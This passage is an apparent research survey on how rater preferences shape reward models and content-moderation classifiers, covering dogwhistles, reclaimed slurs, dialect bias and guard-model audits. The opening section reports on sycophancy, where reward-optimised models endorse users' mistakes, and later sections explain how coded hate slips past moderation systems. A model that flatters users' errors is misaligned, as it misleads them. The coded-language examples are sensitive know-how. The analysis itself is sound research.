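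Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse whatever the user seems to believe. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment used finished reward models, so it supports the claim about optimisation better than the claim that raters' choices caused the bias.

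They also derive the smallest correction that stops the unwanted behaviour from growing, a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever a response shows it. In the example of the two drafts, the penalty would be 0.16. But applying it requires detecting coded drafts reliably, and a developer who could do that could have told the raters about the code.

### When raters differ in ways the model can't see

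The reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the rater's knowledge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves richer students a little time but may keep poorer ones from learning how to afford college.

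They prove that when raters differ in such hidden ways, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. Borda count is a voting rule, so developers who pool their raters' comparisons are in effect holding an election under it.

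The 17 percent threshold therefore holds only when there are two drafts. Suppose 20 percent of raters know the code, so that the plain draft beats the coded one 52 to 48. Against a dull third draft, the coded draft wins 68 percent of the time, because 85 percent of uninformed raters prefer its livelier writing, while the plain draft wins 60 percent. The coded draft's average win rate is 58 percent and the plain draft's is 56, so the coded draft gets the higher reward even though most raters prefer the plain one to it.

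Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the informed raters in this example always chose the plain draft over the dull one, whatever they thought of the two, the plain draft's average would rise to 60 percent and it would win. A group that wanted the code to pass could misreport its preferences in the same way.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel. Suppose each uninformed rater prefers the coded draft by 0.2 points for its livelier style, while each informed rater prefers the other draft by 5 points because of the dogwhistle. If a tenth of raters are informed, the coded draft is worse on average by 0.32 points, yet it could still win most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. Asking raters for scores would help,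 but it would also give more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. It infers that range from patterns across many comparisons. Suppose a draft full of spelling mistakes loses to the plain draft 98 percent of the time, and the coded draft wins slightly more than half its comparisons with the plain one. A single score would predict that the coded draft beats the misspelt one at least 98 percent of the time. But it can win at most 90 percent of those comparisons, because the informed raters reject it whatever the alternative. A distribution with a small cluster of very low rewards can account for both of the coded draft's results.

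The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The model was trained without labels showing which standard each rater had used. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect that information was missing. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful response a higher score on 25.1 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. When the best distributional model scored each response by the bottom 1 percent of its range, that figure was 13.4 percent, and accuracy in judging helpfulness was only two points lower.

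For the coded draft, the bottom 1 percent would fall among the informed raters' rewards, so a tenth of the raters could block it. The method detects that raters disagree, but not who is on which side or why. Scoring by the bottom of the range would therefore also penalise a friendly use of a reclaimed slur that a tenth of raters mistook for abuse. The hidden difference in the test was also large and present throughout the dataset, whereas a code that few raters know and few responses contain would have a much weaker effect on the data.

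### Dialect and opinion in finished reward models

Two studies have examined whose language and opinions reward models favour. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, the dialect that some of the earlier studies call African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse response, and used rule-based software to translate everything into the dialect. On average, the models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often after translation. All 17 did worse, 12 of them significantly, with drops of 1 to 7 points.

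Some of the changes involved safety. Given a mainstream English request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model ranked the response that refused above the one that supplied "1234", but it reversed that ranking in the translated version.

The models also gave the translated responses lower rewards. Mire and colleagues measure the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference expressed in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The gap ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 in favour of mainstream English. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model gave mainstream replies higher rewards on average, by 0.34 to 0.85.

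But the results were mixed for language that people had written or spoken themselves. On 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, paired with human translations into mainstream English, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American Language version and two had no clear preference. Neither test is ideal. These texts had no prompts, which reward models normally expect, and some of the large effects in the other test probably come from the translation software. In an earlier check, students who spoke the dialect rated part of the software's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

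It is also unclear whether a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect than when it used standard English. The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse, because a better answer should remain better in any dialect.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with the opinions of demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely they matched a group's actual answers. One dataset covered 493 questions and 60 groups of Americans. Agreement depended more on the reward model than on the group. On a second dataset, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1 is a perfect match.

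The order in which the models matched the groups was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. That doesn't mean these people supplied the training data. The measured match also depends on how far apart a model's scores are, because a model that gave every answer nearly the same reward would seem to agree with any group whose opinions were evenly split.

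Elle tried to move the models towards a group's opinions by describing a member of the group in the prompt. This barely helped, and most models matched the group better without the description. A developer therefore can't assume that adding "judge this as a Jewish reader would" will let an existing reward model stand in for Jewish raters. Elle collected most of the results in 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

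Neither study traces a coded phrase from raters to a trained model, and nobody seems to have published one that does. The argument that a code is rewarded when raters miss it, and that further training magnifies the effect, rests on the mathematics and on evidence about other biases. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect comparisons of drafts like the two above from raters with and without a note on the code, train a reward model on each set, and count how often chatbots trained with each reward model use the code.

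### Penalties for naming a group

A reward model might also prefer a dogwhistle because it penalises the plain alternative. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten public reward models to score thousands of answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. They compared the results with rankings from a website where 12,515 people had compared the same items in pairs. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but had an average rank of 6,591 among the models, out of roughly 7,500. They also searched one model for the lowest-scoring short answers, and "Jews" turned up for both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever".

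Christian and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If raters mostly see a group's name in abusive responses, a model may learn to avoid the name. The website's users weren't a representative sample, and a group of people is an odd answer to such a question. But if the explanation is right, a reward model could give a sentence that says "Jews" a lower score than one that says "cosmopolitans". That would discourage honest discussion of antisemitism as well as open abuse, and favor coded abuse over both. This is my inference, since the study didn't test any coded terms.

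Such habits can also come from the language model on which a reward model is normally built, which has already been trained on a great deal of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that public reward models differ systematically in their values depending on their base model. The inherited biases appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on different bases, controlling the source and amount of preference data. A reward model whose base was trained on text about "rootless cosmopolitans" might therefore treat the word as suspect even if most raters don't. If the base model's training data didn't include such text, the reward model will depend entirely on the raters.

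### From a group's ratings to a model's behaviour

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any other study to tracing how raters' judgements affect a model's behaviour. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, then trained language models on the ratings of different groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same kind of comparisons as a reward model but doesn't require a separate one. Across seven base models, training on women's ratings produced responses about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's.

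How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with an untrained model, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points, averaging them by 23, and majority voting by 16. Using only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 4. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. Each response had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave the model roughly three times as many examples as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of responses, so requiring agreement discarded most of the data. But averaging leaves only one rating per response and worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data can't explain the whole difference.

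Lower toxicity scores aren't necessarily evidence of better understanding. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the responses, and if it failed to recognize a code that the raters also didn't know, a chatbot could use that code freely and still look safe.

### Recording who the raters were

Outsiders can rarely check whose preferences a commercial chatbot learned. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing an analysis by Chalkidis, reports that developers of major models virtually stopped describing their raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) examined the reports on Google's early Gemini models. One says Google considered raters' gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data, but it isn't clear whether that included preference data. The reports also don't explain how Google screened or trained the raters.

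PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records who the raters were. People from many countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies, and the dataset links their ratings to details such as age, religion, ethnicity and education. A developer can use it to compare what different groups prefer or to train a separate reward model for each group.

PRISM is less useful for comparing how two people read the same text, because participants rated their own conversations. Saakyan and colleagues count about 1,300 raters and 7,500 rated items, with one rater per item. If Jewish participants gave lower ratings than others, they might have read the replies differently or just asked about different things. Like the other datasets with rater demographics, PRISM records religion but not whether someone knows what "cosmopolitan" can mean.

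Once a developer has a reward model for each group, the next question is how to combine them. Pooling favours the largest group. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, instead trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise, over possible language models, the lowest average reward in any group

Suppose 30 percent of Jewish raters and 10 percent of other raters know the code. The coded draft's advantage over the plain one is −0.32 for Jewish raters and 0.16 for the others. Pooling would favour the coded draft if the Jewish group were small. MaxMin favours the plain draft because it leaves the other raters worse off by only 0.16, while the coded draft leaves Jewish raters worse off by 0.32.

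If only 15 percent of Jewish raters knew the code, however, the coded draft would have a small advantage in both groups and MaxMin would choose it. The threshold of about 17 percent still applies, but within each group. MaxMin can also infer groups from patterns in raters' choices. This might identify the people who know a code, whatever their background, if they have judged enough coded responses.

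The rule also needs a common scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so one group's reward of 2 may not mean the same as another's, and which group is "worst-served" can depend on the zero point a developer chooses. The example avoids this by setting the plain draft to zero for both groups, which is a decision about what counts as a neutral response.

The worst-served group is also not always the one that a text targets. If gay raters mildly like a friendly use of a slur and other raters strongly dislike it, MaxMin will favor the other raters' preference. To protect the target group, someone would have to write a rule that names it.

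### Written rules and AI graders

Developers can also replace many of the raters with written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using a list of principles, and its choices train the reward model. This is attractive for coded language because developers can write a rule against known dogwhistles, and the language model will apply it to every comparison. Human raters get tired, and those who recognize a dogwhistle can be outvoted. Shapira and colleagues count their results as evidence for such methods, since a bias in human preferences can't pass into a reward that doesn't use them.

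But somebody still decides whose reading counts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says these methods move important decisions from the people who contribute data to "more centralized authorities", which here means the AI judge and whoever writes its prompt. Ali and colleagues worry that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. A defender can answer that a written rule is easier to criticise than the unrecorded habits of anonymous raters, which is true if the rule is specific and the developer publishes it. A rule like "Avoid hateful content" leaves the AI judge to choose whose reading to use, just as it would leave a human rater to choose.

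A compromise is to write the criteria down and let human comparisons determine their weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes rewards of this kind, in which developers can see how much each criterion contributes and change it. Suppose the criteria include lively style and coded hostility. If other comparisons give style a weight of 0.41, the coded draft's overall advantage of 0.16 implies a weight of about −0.25 for coded hostility. This negative weight reflects the judgments of the informed tenth of raters, and a developer who agrees with them can make the penalty large enough to outweigh style.

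If the list had no criterion for style, the fitted weight for coded hostility would be 0.16, and the model would reward it. Constraining the direction of each weight, as the paper suggests, would hold this one at zero, removing the reward for dogwhistles without adding a penalty. If coded hostility isn't on the list at all, the model is less able to learn either the uninformed raters' mistake or the informed raters' objection.

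All these schemes need a grader that recognises the code. Language models have an advantage here, since GPT-4 and three others beat crowd workers at spotting dogwhistles in 2024. But the models' mistakes are more uniform. If a tenth of the raters in a human pool know a code, their objections reduce its reward. A single AI grader that doesn't know the code will miss it in every comparison. This is most likely with codes that appeared after the grader's training data was collected.

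Even when given a definition and examples, graders make different mistakes. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several language models on Chinese online reviews whose writers disguise their meaning, as in the title phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the largest share of the coded reviews but raised more false alarms, a small Qwen model was the most precise, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. These models are about a year old or more and the codes weren't hateful, but a developer choosing a grader for dogwhistles would face the same trade-off between missed harm and amplified harm.

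A grader that understands a text can still judge it differently from the people concerned. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether chatbots in short invented dialogues were showing faults such as stereotyping or political bias. The dialogues were adapted to each country and covered 11 questions about what counts as a fault. Only one question got the same majority answer in every country, and four got directly opposed answers in different countries. For example, when a dialogue invoked a stereotype, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the chatbot showed bias, while majorities elsewhere said it did so only partly or not at all.

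Gemini 3 Flash, the AI judge that Ayad and colleagues chose for their main experiment, matched the human majority on 67.7 percent of the dialogues. Newer models may do better, but there is a limit to how well any judge could do. The judges agreed most with people in countries where people agreed most with one another, so some of the mismatch probably reflects local disagreement rather than a failure to understand the culture. A majority vote of five people is also an unreliable standard for judging accuracy.

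Saakyan and colleagues found that language models were unreliable substitutes for raters from different cultures, but that models with extra training could help predict which items those raters would disagree about. This suggests that, instead of replacing raters, an AI grader could sort comparisons by likely disagreement and send the doubtful ones to people who know the coded language. A developer would first have to decide which reader's objection should count.

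## How the labels shape moderation classifiers and guard models

Platforms train classifiers on raters' labels and use these classifiers to decide which posts stay up. When raters miss coded language or mistake a joke for abuse, the error affects millions of posts that no rater saw.

### From a label to a removal

The simplest classifiers give each word a weight. Training raises the weight if raters flagged many of the posts containing the word, and lowers it if they passed most of them. To score a new post, the classifier adds up the weights of its words and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

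score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + sum of word weights)))

Here b is a starting value, usually negative because most posts are harmless. Suppose b is −3 and the f-slur has a weight of 4, because most training posts that contained it were abusive. The friendly words in the gay man's greeting add −0.5, so the greeting scores 0.62. "Cosmopolitan" has a weight of −0.2, because raters who didn't know the code marked posts that used it as harmless. "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" therefore scores 0.04. A platform that removes everything above 0.5 would take down the greeting and leave the other sentence up.

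Larger models also use word order and context, but they learn from the same kind of labels. The platform chooses the threshold separately, usually long after the raters have finished labeling.

### What early classifiers learned

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose vocabulary resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white American neighbourhoods. In almost every category of abuse, the classifiers flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often. The largest gaps came from a dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped to build. The classifier trained on it labelled 17.3 percent of Black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9 percent hate speech, compared with 6.5 percent and 1.9 percent of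 white-aligned tweets.

Some of this reflects vocabulary. The form of the n-word ending in "-a" was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that word, most of the gaps shrank, and two of the gaps in hate speech reversed. For example, the same classifier flagged 57.8 percent of the Black-aligned tweets and 64.5 percent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with the b-word, though, another classifier was 2.7 times as likely to flag the Black-aligned ones as hate speech. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study can't show how many of the flags were wrong.

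Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, dealt with that problem by writing their own test cases, 3,728 short texts with known answers. Five trained annotators checked each text, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, as well as Perspective API and a commercial filter called SiftNinja. The systems correctly passed only 18.5 to 39.5 percent of the reclaimed slurs. The same results, expressed as the share of texts that each system flagged, look worse:

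| Type of text | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful use of a slur | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Reclaimed slur | 61% | 67% | 72% | 82% |
| Harmless swearing | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

All four systems flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two sets may not contain the same mix of slurs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that any of the systems could tell the two uses apart. They had no such trouble with swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

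HateCheck's labels are also unusually clear. Its annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, far higher than community raters have achieved on real posts containing slurs, so the systems were failing on the easy cases.

### How one classifier's mistakes spread

Researchers have used Perspective for more than moderating comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat it as measurement infrastructure for computational social science, research on language technology and the evaluation of language models.

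Using Perspective to filter a language model's training text could have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the text contains 1,000 hateful and 1,000 reclaimed uses of slurs, and Perspective flags them at the rates in the table. Filtering would leave 340 hateful uses and 284 reclaimed ones, so the model would be trained on fewer slurs, but a slightly larger share of them would be hateful. Most coded posts would also remain, because Perspective tends to give them low scores.

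Researchers who also use Perspective to test the finished model are unlikely to notice the problem. A chatbot that wrote the "cosmopolitan" sentence would probably get a good score, and one that quoted a drag queen might get a bad one. The people who labelled Perspective's training comments have therefore influenced which language models look safe, although they weren't asked to assess language models.

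Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, explains in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the studies that relied on Perspective's scores.

### From learned weights to written policies

Many platforms are replacing classifiers like Perspective with language models that apply a written policy. The policy might define hate speech and list exceptions, and the model is used to check whether a given post breaks the rules. A platform can change its rules by editing the policy, without collecting new labels.

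Some of these systems are general chatbots, and others are guard models. The main guard models differ in how much of the policy a platform can see and change:

| System | Policy it applies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | A published list of 14 hazards | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the hazard |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 13 kinds of harm, used in training but not named in its answers | Three yes-or-no answers |
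| ShieldGemma (Google) | A written policy that the user supplies | A probability that the text breaks it |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Fixed categories, such as hate and harassment | A score for each category |

ShieldGemma shows how a written rule becomes a number. The model reads the policy and the post, and calculates a raw score for each word that could come next. If z is the raw score, then

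P(violation) = e^z("Yes") / (e^z("Yes") + e^z("No"))

A platform normally acts when this exceeds 0.5, so there is still a threshold.

Guard models also depend on labels, because developers train them on examples that somebody has already judged. According to Sabadin and colleagues, much of the training data for languages other than English is machine-translated from English. A dogwhistle may lose its second meaning in translation, and a code that exists only in Polish won't appear in the English source data.

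Policies also don't settle every case. LlamaGuard's definition covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race, so it shouldn't cover a friendly greeting. ShieldGemma's standard hate speech policy names racial slurs as a violation but permits positive references to a protected group, and a post that uses a slur affectionately arguably contains both.

### An audit of nine systems on reclaimed slurs

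In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how such systems handle reclaimed language. They tested the four guard models in the table, four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective for comparison. They used the 300 slur-containing posts that Chance and other colleagues had collected earlier. A post counted as reclaimed if most of its community raters thought it was, assuming the author belonged to the group. About 59 percent of the posts met this standard.

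Cohen's kappa between the systems and the raters' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. LlamaGuard often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, almost always under "hate". WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post in the collection.

Chance and Chang expected the general-purpose models to do better, on the theory that safety training makes a model less sensitive to context, but they found no consistent difference. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma scored higher than Gemma 2, and Llama 3 and LlamaGuard were almost level. Whether a reclaimed post stays up may therefore depend on which company's product a platform uses. It may also depend on when the post is checked. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation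 of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) detected unannounced changes in what OpenAI's models refuse to write about.

Chance and Chang next gave the systems more help, which for ShieldGemma was a policy statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. Its F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, one of the largest gains in the study. But the statement also lowered the violation scores of derogatory posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word the two drops were nearly equal (0.13 and 0.15), and for the b-word the derogatory posts' scores fell more than the reclaimed posts' scores. ShieldGemma had become more lenient in general, which looks like progress on F1 when most of the posts are reclaimed. Even a system that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.74.

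The systems that answer in words received definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". The definitions improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. Without definitions, the models' explanations mentioned emojis, playfulness or power. With definitions, the explanations mostly repeated their vocabulary, whichever label the model chose. LlamaGuard and WildGuard did not accept such instructions. Chance and Chang conclude that a platform can correct a system only if the system's policy is open to inspection and editing. This makes sense, though it rests on two systems that couldn't be adjusted.

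The low agreement is weaker evidence against the systems than it looks. The audit relied on community raters' judgements of reclamation, and the raters agreed very little on these (an alpha of 0.05 to 0.18). At that level, a single rater's answers would match a majority vote of five others with a kappa of very roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The best systems may therefore agree with the community's majority about as well as an ordinary member does. The raters agreed more about whether a slur was derogatory, so that question would have been a fairer test. With 100 posts per slur, a slightly negative kappa is also hard to distinguish from zero.

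Some of the systems weren't built to identify derogatory language. LlamaGuard reports hazards and WildGuard classifies requests to a chatbot, so Chance and Chang had to treat "unsafe" or "harmful request" as "derogatory". They acknowledge that this simplifies the tools' output and that the results don't measure how well the tools do their intended jobs. It is also unclear how Omni-Moderation produced written explanations, since the same paper describes it as returning scores. WildGuard's result is the hardest to excuse because it flagged every reclaimed post, which makes it useless for this purpose, though a platform would get that result only by using the tool for something it wasn't designed to do.

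### Do newer models do better?

The language models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested three newer ones: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2. None was among the strongest models of 2026, but platforms tend to moderate with cheap, fast models like these. Badhe and Tiwari gave each model HateXplain's definitions of hateful, offensive and normal posts and had it sort 500 posts from that collection.

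Of those posts, 137 mentioned a protected group but weren't hateful according to the dataset's labels. Gemini classified 41 percent of them as hate speech, Gemma 49 percent and GLM 55 percent. Gemini's error rate varied widely by group. It wrongly flagged 9 of the 11 posts that mentioned Jews and 14 of the 23 that mentioned Black people, but only 4 of the 29 that mentioned women.

Some of these mistakes are matters of degree, because the "not hateful" category includes posts that the raters found offensive. Others may not be mistakes, because HateXplain's raters disagreed about nearly half its posts, and a model may occasionally have correctly flagged hostility towards Jews that most of the raters missed.

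Badhe and Tiwari then added ten rules to the policy, which a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote after it analysed the errors on 480 labelled posts. The rules came with exceptions that the moderating model had to check before it looked for violations. Gemini's false alarm rate on the 137 posts fell from 41 to 17 percent, and GLM's fell from 55 to 26 percent, although nobody had adjusted the rules for GLM. Gemini's false alarms on posts about gay people disappeared, but it still flagged 7 of the 11 posts about Jews.

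The same method had the opposite effect on a second dataset, Social Bias Frames. Given only the policy, Gemini mostly erred by missing implied prejudice, so the new rules focused on coded and implied stereotypes. Accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent, but Gemini also wrongly labeled more posts as hate speech, up from 2 to 5 of the 27 harmless or merely offensive posts that mentioned a protected group. Three extra posts are weak evidence, but a list of what to look for could easily have this effect.

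Badhe works at Google, which makes two of the three models, though the results without the added rules don't make those models look good. The rules also reintroduce the raters' judgments by recording, in plain English, where a dataset's raters disagreed with a model's reading of the policy. This makes the raters' influence easier to inspect than it would be in a word weight, but if the raters didn't know a code, the rules may teach the model to ignore it.

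### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and another guard model called PolyGuard. For each language, the researchers compared harmless text that looked like hate, such as a hateful statement quoted in order to condemn it, with hateful text that contained no slurs, swear words or open insults.

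The table shows the share of harmless texts that each system flagged, followed by the share of hateful texts that it missed:

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
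| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list never flagged a harmless Hindi text, because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the test texts. False alarms alone would therefore suggest that it treats Hindi speakers best.

Sabadin and colleagues used AUC to measure how reliably each system scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, regardless of where its threshold was set. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same texts. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system's AUC was between 6 and 55 percentage points below the speakers' accuracy. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55 percent of the "harmless" texts hateful.

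The larger guard models improved on the small one much more in some languages than in others. In nine of the eleven languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the AUC never exceeded 0.59, close to guessing, even though PolyGuard's training data included both languages.

Small samples can exaggerate differences between languages. If a system had a true error rate of 10 percent in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 texts in each, the best and worst results would still differ by about 9 points on average. Sabadin and colleagues accounted for this by shuffling the results between languages and measuring the gaps that chance alone produced. The larger Qwen3Guard's gap in missed hate was 69 points, compared with 24 expected by chance. But PolyGuard's gap in false alarms was no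 larger than chance would produce. That undercuts the paper's headline claim that PolyGuard both silences Arabic speakers most and protects them worst. Only the claim about protection has good support, and even there PolyGuard misses more hate in romanised Hindi than in Arabic.

All three authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which sells software for detecting harmful behaviour online. Nicola Harding co-founded the company and Sarah Kingston advises it. The paper argues that systems should look for harmful behaviour rather than harmful words, which is Tuteliq's approach. It discloses the authors' interest, tests no Tuteliq product, and makes its code and results available so others can check the figures. The results show that existing systems do badly, but not that Tuteliq's approach would do better. The guard models were also used outside their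 usual role of checking requests to chatbots.

None of this measures how well the systems recognise dogwhistles. A typical hateful text in the English test says that a named group belongs in a zoo, which readers can understand without knowing any code. Even the larger Qwen3Guard still missed 9 percent of the hateful texts in that test.

### Does a definition help a model find coded antisemitism?

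Antisemitism makes a better test of whether models miss coded language, because so much of it is indirect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) ran eight open models on 11,315 tweets. Human annotators had labelled 17 percent of the tweets antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition. The models' instructions ranged from no definition to the full definition with its list of modern examples.

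The definition alone made little difference to most models. Adding the examples helped most of them in one set of tests but made two worse, which is surprising because the annotators had worked from the same document. A list of five steps for reading a post helped consistently. The steps included looking for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, considering whether the author was spreading antisemitism or warning about it, and judging the author's attitude to Jews. When Patel and colleagues removed one step at a time, most models seemed to do slightly better without the step that told them to compare the post with the definition.

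The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.66. A system would get about that score if it found two thirds of the antisemitic posts and a third of its flags were wrong. The models flagged posts, including news reports and quotations, just because they contained an offensive term. They also flagged a misspelling of "likes" that produced a slur.

Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, found that definitions can help with one task and hurt another. They tested models on short reports of incidents, such as vandalism at a synagogue, instead of social media posts. GPT-4o recognised 98 percent of the antisemitic incidents in an Anti-Defamation League database without definitions, but 91 percent when given a one-sentence definition of antisemitism and a short description of each category.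 The same additions barely changed how many real incidents a small Llama model recognised, but they raised its false alarm rate on invented reports of harmless Jewish events, such as a folk dance class, from 1.6 to 13.4 percent.

Definitions helped GPT-4o classify the kind of antisemitism a report described. Its F1 score for reports involving historical tropes and symbols rose from 62 to 75 percent. Labelled examples were more useful for physical acts such as vandalism. Halevy and colleagues used models from 2024. A person had already described each incident in plain words, so recognising it was easier than interpreting a coded post.

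Neither study reports how often models recognise particular codes, but both suggest why a policy definition might not be enough. The definition explains what antisemitism is, but not that "271" refers to Holocaust denial or that "cosmopolitan" has been used to mean Jews. A model that lacks those facts can apply the definition correctly and still fail to flag a post that uses these codes. A glossary would supply the facts, but it could also lead the model to flag more innocent uses.

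### Why one threshold can't fix both errors

In the example at the start of this section, the friendly greeting scored 0.62 and the "cosmopolitan" sentence scored 0.04. No threshold would let a platform remove the sentence and keep the greeting, because the greeting is above any threshold that the sentence is above.

If the scores were accurate probabilities of harm, there would be a sensible way to choose the threshold. A platform should remove a post when

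score > cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed harm)

A platform that considers a missed harm four times as bad as a wrongful removal should set its threshold at 0.2. To catch the "cosmopolitan" sentence, it would have to consider a missed harm about 24 times as bad, and it would then also remove the greeting and many innocent posts. The formula turns an ethical judgement about the two errors into a threshold, but it can't correct a score that is wrong because the raters missed coded language.

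Lowering every score by the same amount has the same effect as raising the threshold, so ShieldGemma's improvement mostly traded one type of error for the other. Setting a separate threshold for each language helps with only part of the problem. The toxicity classifier in the eleven-language study typically gave harmless French texts a score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese texts 0.83, so a single threshold treats the two languages very differently. Separate thresholds would correct that difference, but the classifier would still confuse harmful texts with harmless ones in both languages, because its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

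AUC limits what any threshold can achieve. The larger guard models average an AUC of 0.81 in their nine better languages. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, a platform using a model with that AUC would have to flag about 66 percent of the harmless lookalikes to catch 95 percent of the harmful texts. With an AUC of 0.99, it would have to flag only 5 percent.

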